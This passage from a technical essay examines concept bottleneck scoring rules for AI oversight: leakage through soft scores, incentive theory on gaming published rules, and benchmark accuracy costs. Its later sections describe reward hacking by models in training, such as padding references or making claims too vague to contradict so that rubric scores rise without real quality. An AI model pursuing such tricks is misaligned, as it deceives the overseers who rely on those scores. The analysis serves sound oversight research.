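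*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead measures leakage as any accuracy above the best possible from the true concepts alone. In the example, the best predictor using the true concepts is right half the time and the soft score allows 100% accuracy, so the leakage is 50 percentage points. This measure is easy to understand, but it misses leakage in a system whose other errors keep its accuracy below that maximum.

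### How the extra information gets in

A soft score can leak even if nobody trained the scorer to predict the verdict. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain this geometrically in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. If inputs are points on a map, with similar inputs close together, a simple concept classifier draws a line between "present" and "absent", and its soft score depends on how far a point lies from that line. Two points on the same side can lie at very different distances from the line, and so get different scores, for reasons unrelated to the concept.

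Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a dataset in which no point has the concept. The classifier correctly learns to answer "absent" every time. But points with different verdicts lie at different distances from its decision boundary, so the soft scores separate them almost perfectly, while rounded scores do no better than guessing. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found a milder version of this effect with handwritten digits.

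Adding more scores makes this worse. One distance narrows down a point's position on the map, and several distances from different lines can determine it, whatever the lines mean. When Mahinpei and colleagues drew lines at random, leakage grew with the number of lines. Enough hard answers can also locate a point, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 groups. By the true-value formula, correct hard answers leak nothing, because the true answers already contain the information. But a reader who assumes that the rule relies on what the concepts mean could still be wrong.

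Joint training, where the scorer and the rule learn together, rewards the scorer for smuggling information about the verdict into its concept scores. The usual training penalty for a present concept is the negative logarithm of its score. In the one-bit example, a scorer that gives every reply 0.9 has an average concept penalty of 0.11, but the rule has to guess the verdict, for a penalty of 0.69. Giving half the replies 0.6, which has a penalty of 0.51, raises the average concept penalty to 0.31 and can cut the verdict penalty to nearly zero. This lowers the total penalty unless λ, the weight on the concept penalty, is above about 3.4.

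A smaller gap between the scores incurs a smaller penalty. Using 0.9 and 0.89 would give a net benefit up to a λ of about 120, provided the rule could distinguish the two scores. This is consistent with Parisini and colleagues' finding that raising λ in trained models reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

The extra information in a concept score can be unrelated to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies a person as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

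A concept score is more likely to carry extra information when the rule that uses it is very simple. Suppose a chatbot should include a warning in risky answers but not in harmless ones. No weighted sum of "risky" and "contains a warning" can separate the good answers from the bad, because a warning should count in favor of a risky answer and against a harmless one. Parisini and colleagues found that when the rule is too simple for the task, training tends to distort the concept scores to compensate, which can make the scores harder to interpret.

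### Leaks from a frozen language model

In most of the systems described so far, people write questions for a language model whose weights stay fixed. Joint training can't corrupt such a scorer, because it receives no training signal from the verdict. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* instead uses the correct class of each training text to adjust the concept scores, then trains a layer to predict the adjusted scores, so the scores include information about the verdict by design. Even with fixed weights, a developer could bring back a weak form of joint training by rewriting the prompts until the final verdicts improve.

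The geometric leak does apply to a frozen model's soft scores, because the probability of "yes" can depend on anything in the prompt, including tone, topic and length. How much this matters depends on how the weights are set. McInerney and colleagues fitted weights to patients' outcomes, so their formula could learn to use whatever else the scores contained, and its 105 features gave it many ways to do so. The invented company set its three weights by hand, so its rule can't learn to do this. Even so, a change from 0.6 to 0.9 on a concept with a weight of 3 raises the total by 0.9, enough to change some verdicts.

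A language model's concept scores can also leak in a way that a small image classifier's probably can't. The model was trained on many descriptions of scams, and may classify a reply as a scam before assessing whether the user consented. If that classification lowers the consent score, the score partly reflects the verdict it is supposed to support. In human raters this is called the halo effect, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes as an overall impression influencing the separate scores.

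If the model's overall impression influenced the scores for all three of the company's concepts, the formula would count that impression three times, while an auditor would see three separate reasons. The system would in effect be judging holistically and then applying a formula. Rounding the scores wouldn't help when the impression pushed a score across 0.5.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores each criterion in a separate call to avoid halo effects. This prevents one written answer from influencing the next, but if each call includes the whole reply, the model can still form the same impression every time. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests a similar effect by showing judges a random score presented as a genuine earlier one, and concludes that such scores compromise the judges' independence. However, those judges were given a verdict, while a scorer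 influenced by its own impression of the reply would have to infer one.

### What a missing concept does

The incentive for leakage is strongest when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses completeness as I(y; x | c) ≈ 0, where y is the verdict, x is the whole input, and c is the full set of true concept values. When this holds, someone who knows every concept's true value learns almost nothing more about the verdict by reading the text.

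The company's list doesn't include whether the user is a child. Suppose a group of replies all have the same true values for private data, misleading content and consent, but half went to children and should be flagged, while the other half went to adults and shouldn't be. A rule that uses only these values must treat all the replies the same way, so it gets half wrong. Neither better weights nor a more accurate scorer can fix this.

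Unless someone adds the missing concept, only leakage can recover the lost accuracy. For example, the score for "asks for private data" might be slightly higher when the user writes like a child, and a fitted rule could use that difference. Leakage is limited because the scorer computes its scores from the text, so they can't contain more information about the verdict than the text does. I(y; ĉ | c) is therefore never greater than I(y; x | c), and both are close to zero if the list of concepts is complete.

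A single score can still be misleading when the list of concepts is complete. Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task where the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. When training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, the score for the first concept came to track the final answer instead. The true values of the two concepts already determine the answer, so the system had no outside information to gain, but it would have been wrong to read the first score as a measure of the first concept.

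### The case for benign leakage

Researchers usually treat leakage as a defect to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing it would make concept models useless for most real tasks, because nobody can list in advance every concept that will matter. Asking a language model to suggest concepts doesn't solve the problem, since the resulting systems still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones. User studies suggest that people dislike giving up accuracy, even for a system they understand better. A designer with an incomplete list therefore has to accept some leakage or build a system few people will want.

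Espinosa Zarlenga proposes to keep the leak and control where it goes. Each concept's representation has a part that a person can correct and a residual, r, that carries everything else. The leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency means that the residual holds all the information about the verdict that the named concepts lack, or I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).
- Localisation means that what each named concept contributes to the verdict stays in the part that a person can correct.

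To encourage this, training replaces every concept score with its true value and adds a penalty when the resulting verdict is wrong. The model can best reduce that penalty by using the true values properly and filling the residual with whatever information they leave out.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird-identification task with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. A model with 500 extra unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak, and predicted the named attributes about as well. It also seemed to use them similarly. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two non-leaky models with different random starting points.

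Espinosa Zarlenga sees no clear reason to call a non-leaky model interpretable but not a leaky one. Critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely say how to measure interpretability. Human experts also give partial explanations, and those are still useful. According to this argument, when the list of concepts is incomplete, a non-leaky model can explain no more than a leaky one and is much less accurate.

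I find the last step the weakest. A strict model with hard scores and a readable rule may be wrong about the bird, but its explanation is complete because the verdict depends only on the listed scores. The leaky model's explanation omits whatever produced the extra 26 percentage points. Comparing the five largest weights isn't enough, because hundreds of small weights can together have more effect than a few large ones.

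That omission misleads people who rely on the concept names. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so the model learns to encode signs of spread in its other scores. A clinician who sees a high score for grade will think that grade explains the recommendation. If the clinician corrects that score, the information about spread is also erased, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

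Espinosa Zarlenga's separate residual avoids the erasure because corrections don't change it, but it doesn't guarantee that corrections help. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

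Suppose the verdict depends only on consent, the residual records whether the consent score is wrong, and the rule has learned to reverse the score when it is. Every verdict is then correct. But if a reviewer fixes a wrong score, the residual still marks it as wrong, so the rule reverses the corrected score and reaches the wrong verdict.

Verghese and colleagues propose a further training penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the verdict worse. The penalty made such corrections less common in their tests but did not eliminate them.

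Whether leakage is benign depends on whether the system is meant for prediction or accountability. Leakage is acceptable in a tool that selects which transcripts a person should read first, because a missed case does more harm than an incomplete explanation. If a rule is used to penalise someone, or a company publishes it as its standard, people must be able to check and contest the reasons for its verdicts, so an accurate verdict reached on unlisted grounds is still a failure. Readable oversight rules appeal mostly because they offer accountability, so the stricter view of leakage suits them better.

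### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1. This limits the score to one bit, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc information bottleneck. But rounding also removes information about how uncertain the model is. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for one class of inputs, so uncertainty is itself a useful clue. With rounded scores, accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than guessing.

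They compromised by running the scorer repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, rounding each answer, and averaging the results. This raised accuracy to 95% on that dataset without bringing back the leak in the datasets designed to expose it. Asking a language model the same question many times and averaging its yes-or-no answers could still bring the leak back. If the answers are random draws from the model's own probabilities, the share of "yes" answers approaches the original soft score, which contains the leak.

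Soft scores remain useful while a system is under development. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if soft scores predict the verdict better than hard scores do, the concept list may need new or more precise concepts. A company could use that comparison to improve its list and then switch to hard scores.

Independent training keeps the rule from learning to use the extra information in the scores. But it requires people to label concepts by hand again, and the rule can't adjust to the scorer's systematic errors. The scores also still contain as much extra information as before, which can push a total over the threshold when the scores are soft.

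Neither remedy stops a language model from inferring the verdict before it scores the concepts, but limiting what the scorer reads might. In an image task, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that the main influence on leakage was how much of the picture each score could draw on. For text, the equivalent would be to show the scorer only the passage that bears on consent. But someone has to select that passage, and the scorer may miss consent that the user gave much earlier.

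Designers who accept that the list of concepts is incomplete can put the unnamed information in a separate, visible term, called a declared side channel. In OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, the ordinary reward model's score already serves this purpose, and an auditor can at least see how much it contributed. However, the system may come to rely on the side channel and stop using the concepts.

Kalampalikis and colleagues reduce this risk by randomly switching off the side channel during training. They also measure the share of predictive power that comes from the concepts, and treat anything above one half as adequate. That threshold is lenient for an oversight rule, because it allows nearly half of the predictive power to come from something nobody can read. A side channel also doesn't stop the named scores from carrying extra information. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model an extra unnamed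 value to hold a missing concept, the value didn't reliably capture it, and the named scores still leaked information.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo confine the leak to particular cases. They first build a decision tree from hard concepts alone. If a branch ends with mixed verdicts, they let the tree split again on a soft score and measure how much uncertainty that split removes. An auditor can then see which verdicts rest on named concepts and which depend on a threshold such as "probability above 0.8". But the auditor still can't tell from the tree why a case at 0.81 should get a different verdict from one at 0.79.

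## What incentive theory predicts when the scoring rule is known

Leakage can mislead an auditor even when nobody is trying to influence the scores. Once a score determines who gets a loan, a job or a training reward, the rated party has a reason to change it. Economists study this as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants work done but sees only some of its results, and an agent, such as a worker, responds to whatever the principal pays for.

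### Paying for what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina even gave students the answers.

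The outcome depends on how the two kinds of teaching affect each other. They are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the measured task when the other can't be measured at all. If test scores contain no random error, it is:

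bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, which is measured, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured teaching. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's costs, is the amount of unmeasured teaching lost for each extra unit of measured teaching. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 2 and the ratio is 0.5, the best bonus is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. If the two kinds of teaching are complements and the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus rises to 4, because paying for basic skills now increases unmeasured teaching too. Random error in the scores lowers the best bonus if teachers dislike risk.

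In an extreme case, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care over details, which the homeowner can't. They assume that the builder willingly does some work for a fixed wage, that attention moves freely between the tasks, and that a job done with no care is worthless. A builder offered any bonus for finishing on time then gives all their attention to that, so a fixed wage is better, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

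A rubric for medical answers could have the same effect if it rewards listing side effects and recommending a doctor but has no criterion for a correct diagnosis. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are to weaken the reward, monitor the neglected task, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. Splitting the tasks is of little use for a chatbot because each reply has to be both cautious and correct.

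Teachers who concentrate on basic skills neglect other skills, but they do at least teach the basic ones. Gaming is worse, because the score rises without any improvement in the property it is supposed to measure.

### When weights can favour honest work

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model this problem directly. An agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several actions, some honest and some not. The evaluator sees only features, such as a test result and a homework mark. Each feature depends on the actions as follows:

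F = f(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)

x₁ is the effort spent on the first action, and a₁ is how strongly that action raises the feature. The function f is always increasing but may have diminishing returns. The evaluator combines the features into a score, and the agent chooses actions that maximize it.

Suppose a company pays a writer according to two concept scores, A for "cites sources" and B for "claims match the sources". One unit of honest research raises both scores by 1. Padding the text with irrelevant references raises A by 3 and leaves B unchanged. For simplicity, neither activity has diminishing returns.

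| One unit of effort | A | B | Total, weights 1 and 1 | Total, weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest research | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Padding the references | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Making claims too vague to contradict | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Padding outscores research 3 to 2 when the weights are equal, but research wins 4 to 3 when A has a weight of 1 and B has a weight of 3. Research wins whenever B's weight is more than twice A's, so the company can solve the problem by changing one weight.

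The last row adds another trick, which is to make claims so vague that no source could contradict them. The scoring rule favours research over vagueness only if the weight on A is at least twice the weight on B, and it favours research over padding only if the weight on B is at least twice the weight on A. No positive weights meet both conditions, and if one weight is set to zero, nothing in the score discourages the trick that raises the other concept.

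A more complicated formula doesn't help either. A writer who spends half a unit of effort on each trick scores 1.5 on both concepts, while honest research scores 1 on both, so any rule that gives more credit for higher scores rewards the tricks more than the research. A rule that flags very high scores fails too, because spending a third of a unit on each trick produces the same scores as research and leaves a third of the effort unspent.

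Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this reasoning into a general test. They calculate the least effort, spent in any way, that matches one unit of the desired action on every feature. A monotone rule never lowers the total when features rise, and always has at least one feature whose increase raises it. If the least effort is below one unit, as with the two-thirds here, no monotone rule can induce the desired action. If it is exactly one unit, some weighted sum can. So if any monotone rule can induce the action, a linear one can too.

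This result supports readable rules, because a company in this model can't improve incentives by replacing its weighted sum with something harder to read. In the example with two tricks, the company has to change the concepts or improve the scorer rather than keep adjusting the weights.

A scoring rule can encourage honest work even when that work isn't the best way to raise any single score. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a unit of effort raises the test mark by 3 if spent cheating, the homework mark by 3 if spent copying, and both marks by 2 if spent studying. Matching one unit of studying takes two-thirds of a unit each of cheating and copying, or 4/3 units in total. Suitable weights on the two marks can therefore make studying the student's best choice.

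A designer should therefore look for concepts that honest work improves together but that require different tricks to fake. The halo effect threatens this approach. If a confident tone improves the scorer's overall impression and raises A and B by 1.5 each, it beats honest research under any choice of weights. Adding concepts does not protect against a trick that raises all of them.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how each action affects each feature, that the agent finds the best response, and that all agents are alike. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) describes later work in which nonlinear rules can do better than linear ones when agents differ in what their effort achieves. A chatbot's opportunities similarly differ between prompts, since invented references may be easy to pass off in a history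 answer but not in a recipe. That is a reason to use different rubrics for different kinds of request.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also do not settle which rules work best when the output must be pass or fail, as with a system that flags replies. Ahmadi and colleagues study that case and show that a higher cutoff can offset gaming. Suppose a bank wants borrowers with a true score of at least 60, and every applicant finds it worthwhile to add up to 10 points by gaming. With a cutoff of 70, all the qualified applicants, and only they, can pass. But many of them have to game to pass, and the bank gives up the chance to encourage unqualified applicants to improve. The approach also depends on gaming being equally hard for everyone.

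### What happens to a missing concept

An incomplete list of concepts makes some verdicts wrong even when the texts are fixed, and it can do much more damage when a system is optimizing its replies to raise the total. Under the invented company's training reward, a reply that says only "Hello" gets 5/7, or about 0.71, because it neither asks for private data nor misleads the user. The earlier reply, which asked for private data with consent, got 0.57. Usefulness isn't on the list, so being useful doesn't raise a reply's score.

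Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens to such omitted attributes. In their model, a person wants as much as possible of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot then increases an objective that includes only some of these attributes until it can't increase it further. In their first theorem, they prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase an included one.

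Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total value of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. Its objective rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total value falls by almost 30%, from 20 to about 14.1.

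That loss is limited, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may not even be harmful. Their second theorem says when the loss has no limit. Two conditions matter:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses, under some further technical conditions.
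- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A feed can't have less than no diversity, but well-being might keep getting worse.

Given the first condition, the robot will end below any given level of value, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true of every incomplete objective, so choosing the listed attributes more carefully doesn't prevent it.

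Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the robot to leave all the omitted attributes unchanged, so that every gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain, but this is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep revising the objective so that it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and doesn't waste resources. Without the assumption about waste, the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

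A rubric that is adequate for judging a model's current replies may become a poor reward as training changes those replies. This favours short rounds of training, with people reading samples between rounds and adding whatever has got worse to the rubric.

### Whether publishing the rule makes matters worse

Companies often keep scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan don't consider secrecy a robust defence, because people can learn about a rule from its decisions, and insiders then have an advantage. Publishing a rule could still make gaming much easier, and theoretical results are mixed on how much harm this would do.

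#### A model in which disclosure helps

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers a firm that wants to hire talented applicants at a fixed wage but can't observe talent, so it uses two features. The causal feature, such as education, makes people more productive, and talented applicants can acquire it more easily. The correlational feature, such as a hobby that is more common among talented people, doesn't affect productivity, and anyone can fake it with almost no effort.

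When the rule is secret, applicants know that the firm scores education, the causal feature, but not that it also scores the hobby. Talented applicants already stand out because of their hobby, so they invest little in education. When the firm publishes the rule, less talented applicants take up the hobby too, and it no longer signals talent. Talented applicants then have to invest in education to stand out.

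Disclosure helps the firm in two situations. If education is much easier for talented applicants, only they acquire enough of it, so the firm can tell the groups apart. If their advantage is small, both groups acquire it and the firm hires both, which still benefits the firm if education raises productivity enough. The firm may benefit more from disclosure when the hobby was a good predictor, because that is when talented applicants had the least reason to study.

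Applicants often lose when the firm gains, because they pay for the extra education. Both sides sometimes benefit, mostly when education has a moderate cost and everyone gets hired.

Whether publishing a scoring rule improves writing depends on whether the rule rewards something worth improving. If a company's rule rewards real support for claims as well as the number of references, writers who know the rule may improve the support, but if it rewards only the number of references, they just learn what to fake. An auditor can check the list of concepts to see which kind of rule it is before anyone games it.

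#### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured the loss from disclosing a scoring rule with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their app recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to a formula, imitating lenders that use phone records to decide how much credit to offer. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as having a high income, and others if it classified them as intelligent.

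The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. They randomly assigned people to be paid weekly for one change, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts. Outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming, and texts were easier than calls. The variation in people's call lengths was also harder to change than the average length.

They then built these costs into the formula. In the simplest version of their model, the amount a person changes a behaviour equals its weight in the formula divided by the cost of changing it. A weight of 3 and a cost of 1 produce a change of 3, and doubling the cost halves the change. An ordinary formula gives the most weight to whatever best predicted income in the past, while the adjusted formula reduces the weight on behaviours that people can easily change.

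When participants learned how the rule worked, the predictive performance of the ordinary formulas fell by 23% on average, while that of the adjusted formulas fell by about 8%. Much of the loss that seemed to come from transparency therefore came from publishing a rule that nobody had designed to be public.

Their simulation tests a worse case, in which the most informative of three behaviours was also the easiest to change, and some people could change their behaviour ten times as much as others for the same reward. The table gives each formula's average squared error, so lower is better.

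| Formula | Error if nobody games it | Error if people game it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Ordinary, refitted once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Ordinary, refitted twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Ordinary, refitted 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Adjusted for gaming costs | 9.2 | 1.9 |

Björkegren and colleagues chose this example to show how standard methods can fail, so it doesn't indicate how often they do. But it does show that repeatedly correcting a rule can be a slow remedy. The refits in the table used all the earlier data. When each refit used only the latest data, the formula kept switching between high and low weights on the easiest behaviour and never settled.

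The adjustment also raised the error without gaming from 0.27 to 9.2. A company might accept that increase for a training reward, but not for a private tool that sorts transcripts.

The problem in the simulation came from differences in how well people could game the score. If everyone can game it equally well, all the scores rise by the same amount and the ranking stays the same, although people still waste effort. A flagging system with a fixed threshold would be more vulnerable, because a uniform shift can move every bad reply past the threshold.

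To adapt the method to concept scores, a company could ask people or another model to raise each score without changing the property it measures, record how hard that was, and give less weight to the scores that were easy to raise. It would first have to separate faking from improvement, because Björkegren and colleagues' model leaves out changes that make someone more deserving. Studying for an exam, for example, raises the mark but shouldn't be discouraged.

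#### Secrecy and poor scoring rules

In law, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that companies use the threat of gaming to justify far too much secrecy. Disclosure leads to serious gaming only if four conditions hold. The score must be an imperfect stand-in for what matters, people must be able to change the disclosed features, the change must be worth making, and it must not make them more deserving. Many parts of a scoring system fail at least one of these conditions. For example, nobody can game a company's choice of training data.

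They give the example of a charity that wants employees who are devoted to community service. It could require five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, or just ten hours in total. Few uncommitted people would volunteer for five years to get the job, so the charity can safely publish the first rule. The second is easy to game, but it would be a poor measure even if it were secret, because people volunteer briefly for all sorts of reasons.

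Secrecy often protects a bad rule from criticism. If a rule already makes many mistakes, gaming does little further damage, and disclosure lets people who were wrongly rejected correct the error. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest that a company that tolerates many undeserved approvals should have to explain why it worries about them only when someone asks to see the rule.

They accept that secrecy is sometimes justified. The police might identify a gang's members by watching who enters its hideout. This is very accurate until the gang finds out and moves, which it can do at will because its connection to the place is accidental. Secrecy can also be the best choice when a rule is moderately accurate and would cost too much to improve. Even then, the company could give the details to an oversight body and publish the parts that people can't game.

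The argument is persuasive for something hard to fake, such as five years of volunteering, but a language model's concept scores may often be as easy to change as the hideout. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary formula was about as accurate as the random noise allowed until people responded to it. A scorer that agrees with human raters on 95% of ordinary replies might rely on phrases that usually accompany consent. Its accuracy on those replies doesn't show how hard it is to produce the phrases without the consent. Before publishing a rule on the grounds that it is faithful, a company should test it on replies written to fool it.

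### When the rated party is a model in training

The applicants and phone users in these models change their behaviour because they know, or can guess, what the rule rewards. A reinforcement learning policy can change in the same way without representing the rule or intending to game it. Suppose 2 of 16 sampled replies contain padded references, and the scorer gives those two the highest rewards. Training makes similar replies more likely, so later samples contain more padding, which raises the reward further.

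Keeping the weights secret from the model offers little protection during training, because the rewards already reflect them. Publishing the weights for auditors should therefore add little risk at that stage, although a model that has read them might find some ways to game the rule sooner. Secrecy matters more once the rule is used to screen the public, who must learn about an unpublished rule by trial and error.

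Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to trained models on this basis. They require only that a model behaves as if it were dividing limited effort among different qualities of its output. The weight that each quality has in the model's behaviour is:

- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers the quality
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't

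Here w is a quality's true importance, r is its weight in the reward, and λ is how much the reward, rather than what the designers want, drives the model's behaviour. Suppose two qualities are equally important, with w = 1, but the reward covers only the first, so r is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If λ is 0.5, their weights in the model's behaviour are 1 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the model puts 80% of its effort into the first and 20% into the second, instead of splitting it evenly.

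Wang and Huang conclude that models will always underinvest in qualities the evaluation leaves out. But their analysis assumes that effort on one quality never improves another. If two qualities are complements, as when checking sources also makes an answer clearer, rewarding one can improve the other.

They also propose dividing a quality's weight in behaviour by its true importance to predict which qualities a model will overdo. They state that any quality with a ratio above 1 gets too much effort, but when total effort is fixed, whether it does depends on the other ratios too. Suppose three equally important qualities have ratios of 5, 1.2 and 0.5. Under the same square-root assumption, the second gets about 5% of the effort instead of the third it should get. The ratios are still useful for finding the most neglected qualities.

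Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow when models use tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools have at least 55 aspects to evaluate and 20 tools have at least 210. A company that wrote two criteria per tool would cover at most 36% of these aspects with 10 tools and 19% with 20. This may overstate the difficulty, since one check on the final result can catch many faulty interactions, such as a hotel booking that doesn't match the flight.

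Other assumptions fit a trained model less well. Kleinberg and Raghavan's agent finds the best response, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot continues until it can't raise its objective any further. Real training stops earlier and can reinforce only outputs the policy has produced. A trick that would earn a very high reward does no harm if it never appears in a sample. The closest equivalent to the difficulty a human faces in gaming a rule is therefore how unlikely the policy is to produce the trick, and the trick becomes more likely as training makes similar replies more common.

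Trade-offs may also be weaker than the theory assumes. A short reply may have room for only a warning or an explanation, but it can often be made more truthful without becoming less polite. There is no particular reason to expect an omitted quality to fall to its minimum if it doesn't compete with the listed ones, though the reward doesn't protect it either.

Giving every reply the same reward is roughly equivalent to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. The policy has nothing to learn from, so it stays as it was. This can be the right choice when the available scores miss something essential and the model already behaves fairly well, but it doesn't fix a model that behaves badly.

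The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the evaluator knows the available tricks. In the writer's example, the company could work out whether suitable weights existed because the table listed every way to raise A and B. There is no such table for a language model used as a scorer. The tricks exploit the model's mistakes, and developers may discover those mistakes only when a policy starts to exploit them, as some have in training experiments.

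## Benchmark tests of the accuracy cost

Even when nobody tries to game the scores, a rule that uses only a few named concepts may make more mistakes than a model that processes the whole text. The list of concepts may omit one that matters, the scorer may rate some concepts wrongly, or the rule may be too simple to combine the scores properly. Each problem needs a different fix, and a benchmark that reports only the final accuracy doesn't show which of them caused the mistakes.

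A company with enough labelled data could separate them by changing one part of the system at a time. Suppose people have rated every concept in a set of chatbot replies, and the company gets these results:

| What the decision is based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole reply, read by a black-box model | 95% |
| True concept values and the best possible rule | 91% |
| True concept values and a weighted sum | 88% |
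| The scorer's concept values and a weighted sum | 84% |

Missing concepts lower accuracy by 4 points here, since that gap remains even with perfect ratings and the best possible rule. The weighted sum lowers it by another 3 points, and the scorer's mistakes by another 4. The split depends on the order in which the changes are made, since a more flexible rule might make up for some wrong scores. Leakage can also hide part of the loss. Published studies rarely run all four versions, so most measure the total loss without showing where it comes from.

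### Image tasks with concepts chosen by experts

In 2020, Koh and colleagues found that bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, but they tested tasks that suited the design. When grading arthritis from x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. Radiologists use the same ten concepts directly when they grade arthritis, so the list probably left out little that mattered.

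The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and the versions that learned the concepts separately about 24%. Wrong attribute scores are a more likely cause of this gap than missing attributes. The separately trained scorers got only 3.4% of attributes wrong, but with 112 attributes that makes nearly four mistakes per photograph. Missing attributes can't explain much of the gap because the researchers gave all birds in each of the 200 species the same values, recording black wings for every crow if most crows in the data had them. The true values would therefore identify the species unless two species had identical lists.

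A shorter list can cost far more, as Espinosa Zarlenga's test with 22 attributes showed.

Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict both the species and the attributes, without requiring it to base the species prediction on the attributes. Its error in classifying birds was the lowest of all, at 16.2%. Concept labels can evidently improve a black box too, so when a bottleneck beats a black box trained without them, the extra labels may be the reason.

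### Text classification with generated concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* contains one of the larger comparisons for text. The researchers asked ChatGPT for concepts that fit each class, such as "Overpriced" for negative reviews, and used a separate model to score how closely each training text matched each concept. A pretrained language model then learned to predict these scores, and a single layer of weights turned the predictions into a class. The black box used for comparison was the same pretrained model trained directly on the classes.

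The table gives the accuracy with GPT-2 as the pretrained model. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and Yelp Polarity contains customer reviews. Both have two classes, positive and negative. AG News has four news topics, and DBpedia has 14 categories of encyclopedia entry. In direct labelling, a language model answered yes or no for each concept. This method is the closest to what most oversight systems do.

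| Dataset | Direct labelling | Bottleneck, uncorrected | Bottleneck, corrected | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 75.2% | 88.7% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| Yelp Polarity | 92.3% | 93.5% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| AG News | 88.3% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia | 97.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

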